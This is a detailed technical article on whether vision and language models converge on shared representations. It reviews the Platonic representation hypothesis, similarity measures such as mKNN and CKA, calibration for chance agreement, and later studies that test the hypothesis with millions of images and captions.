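The main comparison used 11 language models, by Quanta Magazine's count, from three families: BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models were Transformers of various sizes, trained in five different ways. Huh and colleagues measured each language model's skill by how well it predicts web text. A model that gives the actual next token $w_t$ a high probability needs few bits to encode it, so the average cost of a text is

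$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})}{\text{size of the text in bytes}}.$$

Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. Huh and colleagues computed this value on four million tokens and subtracted it from one, so that a higher score is better.

The language models' agreement with the vision models rose roughly in a straight line with this measure of skill. Agreement was also higher for better vision models. The language models that predicted text best arranged captions more like the way vision models arranged the corresponding pictures, even though they had been trained only to predict text.

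However, the 11 models come from only three families, so they are not independent cases. BLOOM is multilingual, and part of its training data is in languages that do not help with English text. If BLOOM models score low on both skill and agreement, the amount of English in their training data may explain both.

The trend also depends on comparing near neighbours. Huh and colleagues tried a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both models, and varied how many neighbours qualify. When all inputs qualify, this is ordinary CKA. The trend was inconclusive with many neighbours and became clearer as the number fell, so the agreement that grows with skill is mainly about which inputs are close together.

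CLIP models agreed with language models more than the other vision models did. This is expected, because CLIP models learn by matching images with their captions and so are not independent of language. They are therefore more useful here as a reference point. After further training on ImageNet classification, CLIP models agreed less with the language models. Training on a vision task can therefore move a model away from the arrangement it shares with language models, which suggests that the objective matters as well as the amount of training.

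Huh and colleagues also checked whether language models that agree more with a vision model do better on other tasks. They added newer language models, such as Llama 3 and Gemma, and compared each model's agreement with the vision model DINOv2 to its scores on two tests. On HellaSwag, which requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, scores rose linearly with agreement. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, scores seemed to rise suddenly once agreement was high enough.

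Huh and colleagues describe alignment as predicting performance. But larger models tend to do better on nearly every test, so the correlation doesn't show that agreement with vision models contributes to either skill. The link to mathematics may also be specific to the models they used. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) studied 21 language models, most of them newer, and found no significant correlation between GSM8K scores and agreement with vision models. They did find a strong correlation between that agreement and scores on a test of science questions when the captions were detailed.

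### Is 0.16 high or low?

The top score Huh and colleagues discuss is about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that a picture and its caption share, on average, 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. They ask whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain, and leave the question open.

Other scores on the same 1,024 pairs, also with ten neighbours, give some idea of the scale:

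| Comparison | mKNN |
|---|---|
| Two random lists of neighbours | about 0.01 |
| Vision and language, top score of Huh and colleagues | 0.16 |
| Vision and language, DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.143 |
| Two language models (Herbst and colleagues) | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models (Herbst and colleagues) | up to 0.538 |

A score of 0.16 is about 16 times what random lists would give, though choosing the best layers accounts for some of that. It is less than a third of the best score for two vision models. Noise may lower the scores, because in a small and varied collection the tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours can be almost equally close, so which of them is listed is partly arbitrary. But this affects two vision models just as much, and they still share about five neighbours out of ten, so most of the gap between 0.16 and 0.5 must have another cause. However, Herbst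 and colleagues tested only three vision models, two of them successive versions of DINO, so unrelated vision models might agree less.

Part of the gap could come from the captions. A Wikipedia caption may give a building's name or an event's date but hardly describe the picture. Huh and colleagues tested this with a different collection of images, which people had described at length. They had a language model, Llama 3, summarise each description at several lengths, keeping as much visual information as possible. Averaged over all the models, agreement between the language and vision models rose as the captions got longer.

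This is good evidence that missing information lowers the score, because only the descriptions changed. But missing information may not explain the whole gap. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of longer captions levels off well before vision and language models agree as closely as two vision models do.

### Limits that the researchers concede

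The most basic counterexample Huh and colleagues discuss is that each modality carries some information the other lacks. A text can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture easily expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two models can't arrive at the same representation if their inputs contain different information. In their theoretical argument, Huh and colleagues derive a shared representation from how often events occur together. They assume that every observation preserves all the information about the event behind it, but real photographs and captions don't.

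They therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which models converge fully only if their inputs are informative enough and the models are large enough. Otherwise, the information the inputs share and the capacity of each model limit how much the models agree. This version is more plausible but harder to refute, because one can attribute any low score to poor inputs or small models. Testing it would require an independent estimate of how much information pictures and captions share. The experiment with longer captions shows only that the limit moves in the expected direction.

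Huh and colleagues also concede that their evidence comes mainly from images and text. Robotics, for example, still has no standard way to represent the state of the world. They attribute this partly to hardware, which is expensive and slow and so limits the amount and variety of training data. They predict that other fields will eventually follow the same trend.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also notes that researchers may produce convergence themselves. Many want systems that reason or perform like humans, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Researchers also favour designs that run well on the available chips. This objection applies directly to the experiment, since all the vision and language models in the main comparison were Transformers. The comparison varies the modality but provides little evidence about what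 networks of a very different design would learn.

Narrow systems may not converge at all. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little use for the same representation, and each may do better with shortcuts specific to its task. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems trained to do well on many tasks. This restriction also matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns a wide variety of learners.

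### What the study added

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues had already found a similar trend in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), which compared 14 vision models with 14 language models. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many pictures of it, and a language model's vectors over Wikipedia sentences that mention it. They fitted a rotation from the first space to the second on 70 per cent of the concepts and tested it on the rest. In the best cases, the correct word was among the 100 nearest of some 79,000 candidates for about 64 per cent of the concepts. When they shuffled the words, this fell to less than 1 per cent. Within each family, larger language models did better.

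In *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024) used CKA to compare vision and language models on 5,000 captioned photographs. DINOv2 and a language model trained to represent whole sentences scored 0.72, and shuffling the captions lowered the score to 0.01. This seems to conflict with the experience of Huh and colleagues, who thought CKA too strict, but the two studies used different language models and captions. Maniparambil and colleagues used language models that had received extra training on pairs of sentences, and left out GPT-type models because these have no obvious single vector for a sentence.

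Huh and colleagues included GPT-type models by averaging over tokens. They compared whole captions without fitting a map between the models, and they related agreement to a single measure of language skill across several families. Bansal and colleagues had already discussed the possibility that all successful networks represent the world alike, which they called the Anna Karenina scenario. Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis adds that what these networks share is a statistical model of reality. The comparison of pictures and captions mainly tests whether networks represent the world alike, since it measures whether two models agree, not whether the arrangement they agree on matches the world. Huh and colleagues support the claim about reality with theoretical arguments and a small study of colour.

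The larger claim is probably why the paper drew so much attention. If it is right, images should help train language models and text should help train vision models. Huh and colleagues also suggest that language models may make false statements less often with scale. Koepke and colleagues write that supporters of training on text alone saw the hypothesis as a vindication, because if every modality leads to the same representation, one may as well use the most convenient. Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the research community calls the idea obvious and the other half calls it obviously wrong.

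Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four researchers and later co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, thinks they are wrong. He objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain similar information by design, whereas much of what people see has no equivalent in words. Christopher Wolfram, whose own work compares language models, points out that a result on one dataset may not hold on a more unusual one. Isola accepts that the matter is unsettled, but he finds cases of convergence more informative than cases without it, because he thinks models' similarities explain more than their differences. That is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but anyone who claims that models in general are converging also has to account for the cases where they do not.

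## Correcting similarity scores for chance agreement

Larger models have more and wider layers, and both can raise a similarity score even when two models have nothing in common. The upward trend in the 2024 comparison of vision and language models could therefore be partly a side effect of size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) analysed both effects, devised a correction and applied it to the same model families and the same 1,024 captioned pictures.

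### Wide layers look alike

If two layers independently assign random vectors with many dimensions to the same inputs, their CKA can be fairly high, although one would expect it to be near 0. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and have nearly the same length. Each layer's kernel therefore has large, almost equal entries on the diagonal, where an input is compared with itself, and small entries everywhere else. Two kernels of this shape match fairly well, whatever the inputs were.

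Gröger and colleagues show that for such vectors the chance level of CKA is of order $d/n$, where $d$ is the width of the layers and $n$ the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA of any two centred kernels when one pairs the inputs at random:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}(\bar K)\,\text{PR}(\bar L)}}{n-1}, \qquad \text{PR}(\bar K) = \frac{(\text{tr}\,\bar K)^2}{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}.$$

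The participation ratio (PR) is an effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and $d$ if the variation is spread evenly over $d$ directions. For two layers of random noise, each of width $d$, the formula gives roughly $d/(n+d)$.

mKNN behaves differently because it compares lists of fixed length. Two random lists of $k$ neighbours, drawn from the $n-1$ other inputs, have on average a share of $k/(n-1)$ in common, regardless of width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is 10/1023, or about 0.0098.

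| Width of both layers, with 1,024 inputs | Linear CKA of random noise | mKNN of random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.0098 |

The widths in the table span roughly the range in the 2024 comparison. Real layers have lower chance levels than these, because most of their variation lies along fewer directions. But width can inflate the score even when the models do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations have a true CKA of, for example, 0.25, the CKA measured on a fixed number of inputs can still approach 1 as the layers get wider.

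### The best of many layers

Huh and colleagues kept the highest score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model offer 288 pairs of layers, while models with 24 and 80 layers offer 1,920. If $M$ is the number of pairs, $\mu$ the chance level of a single pair and $\sigma$ a bound on how widely its score fluctuates, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

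for some constant $C$. The square root of the logarithm grows slowly, by about 16 per cent between 288 and 1,920 pairs, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, so they don't count as fully separate draws. The effect is nevertheless measurable. When Gröger and colleagues built artificial models out of pure noise, the highest linear CKA was consistently higher between models with 128 layers than between models with two. Deep models also tend to be wide, so each additional layer adds another chance score that width has already raised.

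### Shuffling the pairs

Null calibration estimates the chance level from the two models themselves. For a vision model and a language model, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and again keep the highest.
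4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 500.
5. Sort the 500 shuffled results together with the real one, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up, here the 476th of 501, as the threshold $\tau$.
6. Rescale the real result so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

For example, with a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20. The *p*-value is the share of all scores, shuffled and real, that are at least as high as the real one. With 500 shuffles, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

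Step 2 applies the same shuffle to every layer of a model because shuffling each layer separately would break the relation between layers and make the highest chance score too high. Step 3 has to repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers. When Gröger and colleagues tried calibrating each pair separately and taking the maximum afterwards, the score on their noise models still rose with depth.

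In tests on independent noise, calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width and sample size, and the method falsely detected similarity in at most 5 per cent of cases. It detected shared signals once they were strong enough. However, the procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a collection contains twenty pictures of one cathedral, a valid shuffle has to account for that grouping.

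### The 2024 comparison after calibration

Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. For each similarity score, they calculated how strongly it correlated with the language models' ability, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation before | Correlation after | Model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 | 204 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 | 204 |
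| Rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 | 48 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 | 204 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 | 204 |

Unbiased CKA leaves out the diagonal of the kernel. The rotation score takes longer to calibrate, so its figures cover only the DINOv2 vision models.

The mKNN trend remains after correction because chance contributes little to it. If we treat the 1,024 inputs as independent, the mKNN of random neighbor lists varies by about 0.001 around its average of 0.0098. The highest score that chance would produce among several thousand layer pairs is then only about 0.014, far below the scores of up to 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported.

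Gröger and colleagues conclude that the convergence of global measures largely disappears. That is a fair description of the trend, although a correlation of 0.45 remains. All 204 pairs also stayed above chance on the global scores, so the global similarity itself was real. The result does not undermine the main evidence of Huh and colleagues, who relied on nearest neighbours and had seen only a very weak trend with CKA.

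Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how close neighbours are, not only on which inputs are neighbours. They used a form of CKA whose kernel falls off rapidly with distance, so that only very close inputs count as similar. With the narrowest kernel, raw scores were near 1, but after calibration most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance. They take this as evidence that models do not share local distances. This evidence is somewhat weak, because a kernel that narrow may treat nearly every input as similar only to itself, which leaves little to compare.

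Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis from these results, which holds that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. The name refers to Aristotle's account of relations in the *Categories*. The claim is weaker than the Platonic one, and they present it as a refinement. They found the same pattern between language models and video models, though only the larger video models showed a clear rise in mKNN.

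### Trees that span all the inputs

Comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once, because mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. In September 2026, You and colleagues argued that the dependence on distances explains why the two scores give different results. To show this, they needed a score that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores the distances between them.

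They used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs with the smallest total link length. One can build it by going through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and adding a link whenever it joins two groups that are not yet connected. With $n$ inputs, each model's tree has $n-1$ links, and the overlap of two models is the share of links that appear in both trees.

Example (b) from the first section had six inputs on a line, at 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103 in model A and at 0, 3, 1, 100, 103 and 101 in model B. A's tree links inputs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6. B's tree links 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 4–6 and 5–6. The trees share two of their five links, 2–3 and 5–6, so the overlap is 0.4. Each tree has one long link between the two groups, 3–4 in A and 2–4 in B, which a list of close neighbours would miss.

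On the same 204 pairs of models, calibrated tree overlap generally rose with model size, as mKNN did. All the pairs were above chance, and across pairs the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then made both scores sensitive to distance. They gave each shared link or neighbour a weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\left|\log \tilde D^A_{ij} - \log \tilde D^B_{ij}\right|}{\tau}\right),$$

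where $\tilde D$ is the distance after putting both models on a common scale, and $\tau$ is here a tolerance, not the calibration threshold. If two models disagree about a distance by 10 per cent, the link keeps 91 per cent of its weight at a tolerance of 1 and 39 per cent at 0.1. At 0.01 it keeps almost nothing.

| Tolerance | mKNN retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
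| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some loss is inevitable, because a stricter tolerance can only lower the weights. The rise with model size also flattened for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative than the loss itself. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on distances. They found the same pattern with a different distance measure and with video instead of pictures.

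A spanning tree may be less global than it sounds. Shi and colleagues point out that it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the input's shortest link. These links make up at least half of any tree. In a test with 136 pairs of models, they accounted for about 84 to 85 per cent of each tree and about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly one-nearest-neighbour overlap, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968.

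The remaining links, which connect separate clusters of neighbours, are the real test of the global claim. You and colleagues found that in at least 93 per cent of model pairs, the two models shared more of these links than chance would produce, so some agreement extends beyond nearest neighbours. The evidence that this agreement grows with model size is thin. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the trend was positive at the last layer (0.57), but with only five sizes it was not statistically significant.

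### When calibration removes a real trend

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues raised a different objection to the Aristotelian reading, concerning the order of the steps in null calibration. The real score and the threshold are both maxima over all pairs of layers, but they can come from different pairs. The highest real score tends to come from layers that represent the inputs similarly, while the highest chance score tends to come from the layers with the highest effective dimension. When the pairs differ, calibration subtracts the chance level of layers that did not produce the real score.

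A made-up example shows how this can reverse a trend. In both a small and a large language model, the layer that best matches a vision model has a chance level of 0.05. Each language model also has another layer with a higher chance level.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw CKA at the best layer | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance level at that layer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest chance level at any layer | 0.10 | 0.35 |
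| Score calibrated at the best layer | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Score calibrated as a maximum | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The large model is more similar to the vision model than the small model is at the layer that matters, but calibrating the maximum score ranks the large model lower. This cannot easily happen with mKNN, because every pair of layers has the same chance level.

Shi and colleagues tested the explanation on four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models.

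| Family | Number of sizes | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

For the last three families, Shi and colleagues forecast the thresholds from each model's own vectors before comparing that model with any vision model, and the forecasts were accurate. In the three families that lost their trend, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew nearly four times as fast as the threshold, and the trend survived. The Pythia result contradicted their preregistered prediction that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but it fits their account of the mechanism.

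The reversal on LLaMA-1 looks large, but it rests on only three model sizes. Three sizes can fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six, so no trend in that family could be statistically significant. Another result fits poorly with the explanation. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum should have avoided the mismatch, and Shi and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would then stay positive, but it fell to −0.88.

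Their better evidence comes from comparing fixed layers, either halfway through the model or at the end, without the search. Calibrated CKA still rose with size in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The two groups also disagree about the version of CKA that has its own correction for width. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced its trend from 0.65 to −0.01, while Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend by no more than 0.06 in any family. One group measured trends over all pairs and the other within families, but this difference alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

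Neither objection shows that distances in vision and language models match. If two models ranked all distances in the same order and differed only because one stretched the large ones, a suitable curve would convert one set of distances into the other. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves and found that they explained at most about 0.1% of the mismatch beyond what a straight line explained. The distances therefore differ between the models, whether or not the difference shrinks as models get larger.

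### What a calibrated score rules out

On the 2024 pictures and captions, vision and language models share far more nearest neighbours than chance would produce, and the overlap is greater for more capable language models. All three groups found this after calibration, so neither wide layers nor the search for the best layer explains it. Whether larger models also converge on a global geometry is in dispute, and the answer depends on how one chooses layers and corrects for chance.

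Even the neighbour trend depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values so they would not dominate the distances, and the later groups did the same. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the mKNN trend went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the CKA trend also reversed. The trend therefore holds for the altered vectors, but not necessarily for the ones the model computes with.

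Another limit of shuffling is that it breaks every connection between a picture and its caption, so a score above the threshold shows only that some connection exists, however crude. Two models that only separated portraits from maps and buildings would pass easily, because random captions would not preserve even that division. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires agreement on much finer distinctions. Also, with only 1,024 assorted pictures, an input's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it.

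## Repeating the comparison with millions of images and captions

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., first version April 2026) examines how well vision and language models agree when there are far more than 1,024 pictures to choose from.

### Ten neighbours among a thousand or among millions

Suppose the query is a photograph of a car, and a collection of 1,024 items contains eight other vehicles among its portraits, maps and churches. Both models will probably include all eight in their lists of the ten nearest neighbours, because nothing else is similar. Their agreement shows only that both can tell vehicles from other things. A collection of a million pictures includes thousands of cars, and the ten places go to the cars most like the query. The vision model may pick cars seen from the same angle, while the language model picks captions that name the same make, so the two lists have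 nothing in common even though both are sensible. With ten neighbours, the smaller collection therefore tests coarse agreement about broad categories, while a collection of millions tests fine agreement about which items within a category are most alike.

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in two larger collections, one of a million pairs from English Wikipedia and one of 15 million from LAION, a set of captioned images from the web. They first removed near-identical pictures and repeated captions. With a million items, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in the vision model DINOv2, and from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model OpenLLaMA. The straight-line distance to the nearest neighbour fell by about 30 per cent in both models.

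With ten neighbours, the mKNN between these two models fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The score stayed about the same when the number of neighbours was set at one per cent of the collection. But one per cent of 15 million is 150,000 items, so agreement at that level shows little more than that both models sort items into the same broad groups.

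A score of 0.008 is still far above chance. Lists of ten neighbours drawn at random from 15 million items would score less than 0.000001 on average, so the models agree about 12,000 times as often as chance predicts, compared with 14 times in the original set. Koepke and colleagues reply that the score should be compared with perfect agreement instead of chance, because two identical representations would have the same neighbours however large the collection. By that standard, a score near 1 per cent indicates partial agreement.

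A larger collection might lower the score of any two models, so the study also compared models of the same modality. With one neighbour, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every collection size, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45. Same-modality scores at most halved over a range in which the vision–language score fell by a factor of 50. Two sizes of one model share a training recipe, so they are likely to agree more than models trained differently. DINOv2 and CLIP, which have different recipes, agreed less with each other, but their agreement also held up much better than vision–language agreement.

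The same fall occurred with larger versions of both models, with the language models Gemma and Mistral, and when the researchers chose the best layers again for each collection size. It also occurred when they compared OpenLLaMA with CLIP, even though CLIP was trained on captions. They then had Google's Gemini model describe each of the million Wikipedia pictures in about 500 words. These descriptions raised the scores but did not stop the fall. Scores also fell in comparisons of text with video and with sound, on up to 100,000 clips.

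The best-known trend of 2024, that better language models agree more with DINOv2, also depended on scale. Among a million items, the trend disappeared when the comparison used each item's ten nearest neighbours, but it held when the lists covered one per cent of the collection. So the original trend probably reflects growing agreement about broad categories. The agreement on "local neighbourhoods" that remained after Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance probably reflects broad categories too, because ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about one per cent of the collection and so not very local.

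### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also returned to the original 1,024 pairs to see whether the trend continues in newer language models. They fitted a straight line to 19 models that Huh and colleagues had used, predicting each model's agreement with DINOv2 from its score on a benchmark. They then applied the line to 36 newer models. If $a_i$ is a new model's agreement, $\hat a_i$ the line's prediction and $\bar a$ the average over the new models, the line's success is

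$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the line predicts perfectly, and a negative value means it predicts worse than guessing the average for every model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | $R^2$, original models | $R^2$, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 0.75 | 0.30 |
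| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues on the first two benchmarks, which are close to what language models learn in training. On the other four, the newer models score higher than the old ones, but their representations are no more similar to those of vision models. This is clearest on the science questions, where the trend line fitted the original models well. On the other three, the line fitted even the original models poorly, so its poor fit to the newer ones is less surprising.

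Many newer models, after learning to predict text, are trained further, for example to follow instructions, and this might have reduced their agreement with vision models. But the trend also failed to hold for 25 recent models without such training, this time even on Wikitext (−0.27) and HellaSwag (−0.23). Calibrated RSA and CKA gave negative values on all six benchmarks. However, the only vision models in this test were four sizes of DINOv2. Agreement may have levelled off because the vision models stayed the same, and Koepke and colleagues leave testing whether improving both kinds of model together changes this to future work.

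### Several captions for one picture

The 2024 comparison gave each picture only one caption, but a picture can fit many captions and a caption can fit many pictures. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of generated images per caption from one to twelve, mKNN with ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012. When they increased the number of generated captions per photograph from one to eleven, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.008. It declined similarly for real Wikipedia images and captions that had several partners each.

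This decline is weak evidence about the models. If twelve pictures share one caption, each picture's nearest neighbours are mostly the other eleven. The language model processes that caption only once, so the caption's nearest neighbours are other captions. The two lists of neighbours therefore differ even if the models represent the scene in the same way. RSA and CKA hardly changed when computed on the same vectors, so Koepke and colleagues treat the decline as a limitation of mKNN.

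*Many to Many Yet Convergent* (2025) reports an apparently opposite effect, in which averaging the vectors of several images and several captions of one concept produced stronger alignment than individual pairs did. The paper takes this as a sign that averaging extracts a meaning shared by images and text. The two results are compatible because averaging removes details specific to each image or caption and leaves mainly the concept. On this reading, the stronger alignment is further evidence of coarse agreement.

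### Agreement between and within categories

To separate coarse from fine agreement more directly, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet's validation images, which are sorted into 1,000 labeled classes. They had Gemini describe each image at seven lengths, from one short sentence to more than a thousand words. They then compared DINOv2 with 12 language models, using the agreement between pairs of vision models as a ceiling.

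Vision–language agreement reached 83 to 92 per cent of this ceiling in CKA but only 51 to 58 per cent in RSA. The scores differ because CKA gives more weight to the directions with the most variance. In DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the three largest directions hold about 30 per cent of the variance but carry 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. With only these three directions, the RSA between the models was 0.75. Adding the rest lowered it to 0.55 but lowered CKA by only 0.01. Adding the smaller directions hardly lowered the agreement between two vision models or between two language models, so each modality has consistent structure in these directions that the other does not match.

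Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap is widest in the finest structure, but their figures support this only in part. When they computed RSA within each class, agreement reached 77 to 85 per cent of the vision ceiling, compared with 51 to 58 per cent for all the pictures together. With 1,000 equally represented classes, only about one pair of pictures in a thousand comes from the same class. The overall RSA therefore depends almost entirely on distances between pictures of different things, such as whether a particular spaniel is further from a particular teapot than from a particular lorry. When the researchers averaged each class into a single point, the RSA rose to 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The models therefore agree fairly well on how whole classes relate, but much less on how individual pictures relate to pictures of other classes. Huh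 and colleagues had doubted that such distances matter when they gave up CKA.

Agreement stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and it was still well below the ceiling. Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that the two modalities organise the same information differently. They borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it, and argue that vision and language models have overlapping but distinct ones. An earlier abstract by Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) suggested that the two kinds of model may represent the world equally richly but differently.

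Averaging over tokens, as in the 2024 comparison, could also explain the levelling-off, because it gives a detail mentioned once in 500 words little influence. Language models agreed closely with one another at every length, which shows that their averages contain consistent information. But since all of them were averaged the same way, the averages could all be missing details that a vision model uses.

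### Why a larger set lowers the score

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the collapse comes at least partly from a change of scale. As the collection grows, more items fall close to a query, so its ten nearest neighbours in model A are closer to it. Comparing ten neighbours therefore tests whether the models agree over shorter distances.

Shi and colleagues count the items that cross the edge of this circle when one moves from model A to model B. Choose any distance $\vartheta$ in model B. Let $X$ be the number of A's neighbours that B places further away than $\vartheta$, and $Y$ the number of other items that B places within $\vartheta$. The number of neighbours that differ between the two lists then always satisfies

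$$\min(X, Y) \le \text{neighbours replaced} \le \max(X, Y).$$

Suppose A's three nearest neighbours lie at distances 2, 3 and 9 in B, and three other items lie at 4, 5 and 12. With $\vartheta = 4.5$, one neighbour is beyond the threshold (at 9) and one other item is within it (at 4), so $X = Y = 1$ and B's list differs from A's by one item.

The crossing law extends this to averages. If the evaluation items are independent draws and the distances vary continuously, one can choose $\vartheta$ so that $X$ and $Y$ have the same expected value, $\kappa$. The expected share of neighbours lost is then $\kappa/k$, with an error of at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}/k$. With ten neighbours and $\kappa = 5$, the models should disagree on half the list on average, give or take 16 percentage points.

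The circle shrinks faster when the items effectively fill fewer dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, its radius is roughly proportional to $(k/m)^{1/d}$, where $m$ is the number of items. With $k$ fixed, increasing $m$ from 1,024 to 15 million shrinks the radius by a factor of about 120 in two dimensions but only 2.6 in ten. If $k$ grows in proportion to $m$, the radius stays the same, which explains why the scores of Koepke and colleagues held steady when $k$ was one per cent of $m$.

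Shi and colleagues measured the effect in sets of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. With ten neighbours, the median mKNN of 15 vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about a third with each doubling of the set. Scores fell by about 14 per cent per doubling for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1 per cent for pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed. Scores with ten and with a hundred neighbours were within 4 per cent of each other when the neighbour lists covered the same share of the set. The researchers abandoned their planned test of the crossing law because they found no reliable way to estimate the number of crossings in advance, so these measurements do not test it.

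The law does not make the fall an illusion. It counts disagreements, and two identical models have none at any scale. Shi and colleagues conjecture three possible outcomes as a set grows without limit and $k$ stays fixed:

- Overlap approaches 1 if the models differ only by a local rescaling of distances.
- It settles between 0 and 1 if one model smoothly stretches some directions more than others.
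- It falls to 0 if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together.

The collapse in agreement between vision and language is consistent with the last case. So the change of scale explains why a larger set exposes the disagreement, but the disagreement must already exist.

### Strong and weak criteria of agreement

Shi and colleagues order scores by the relation they compare, from all distances at the top down to lists of nearest neighbours. They extend this ordering to complete tests, which they call criteria. A criterion specifies which relation between inputs to compare, how much mismatch to tolerate, the numbers $k$ and $m$, and how to choose layers and correct for chance. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Spanning trees and neighbour lists are on separate branches of the ordering, because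 neither determines the other.

| Study | What it claims models share | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | A single model of reality | Ten neighbours among 1,024 |
| Gröger and colleagues | Local neighbourhoods | 10 to 100 neighbours among 1,024, and CKA |
| You and colleagues | Structure, both near and far, but not distances | Neighbours and spanning trees among 1,024 |
| Koepke and colleagues | Broad categories | Neighbours among up to 15 million, plus RSA and CKA on ImageNet |

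Much of the dispute comes from answering different questions. Huh and colleagues claim more than neighbour lists can show, Gröger and colleagues limit their claim to what the lists can show, and Koepke and colleagues test whether the lists agree at a finer scale. Lists of ten neighbours and lists of 10,000 do not determine each other, so the finer test is not simply a stronger version of the original. Two models could agree on small clusters but arrange those clusters differently, or arrange the clusters alike but differ within them.

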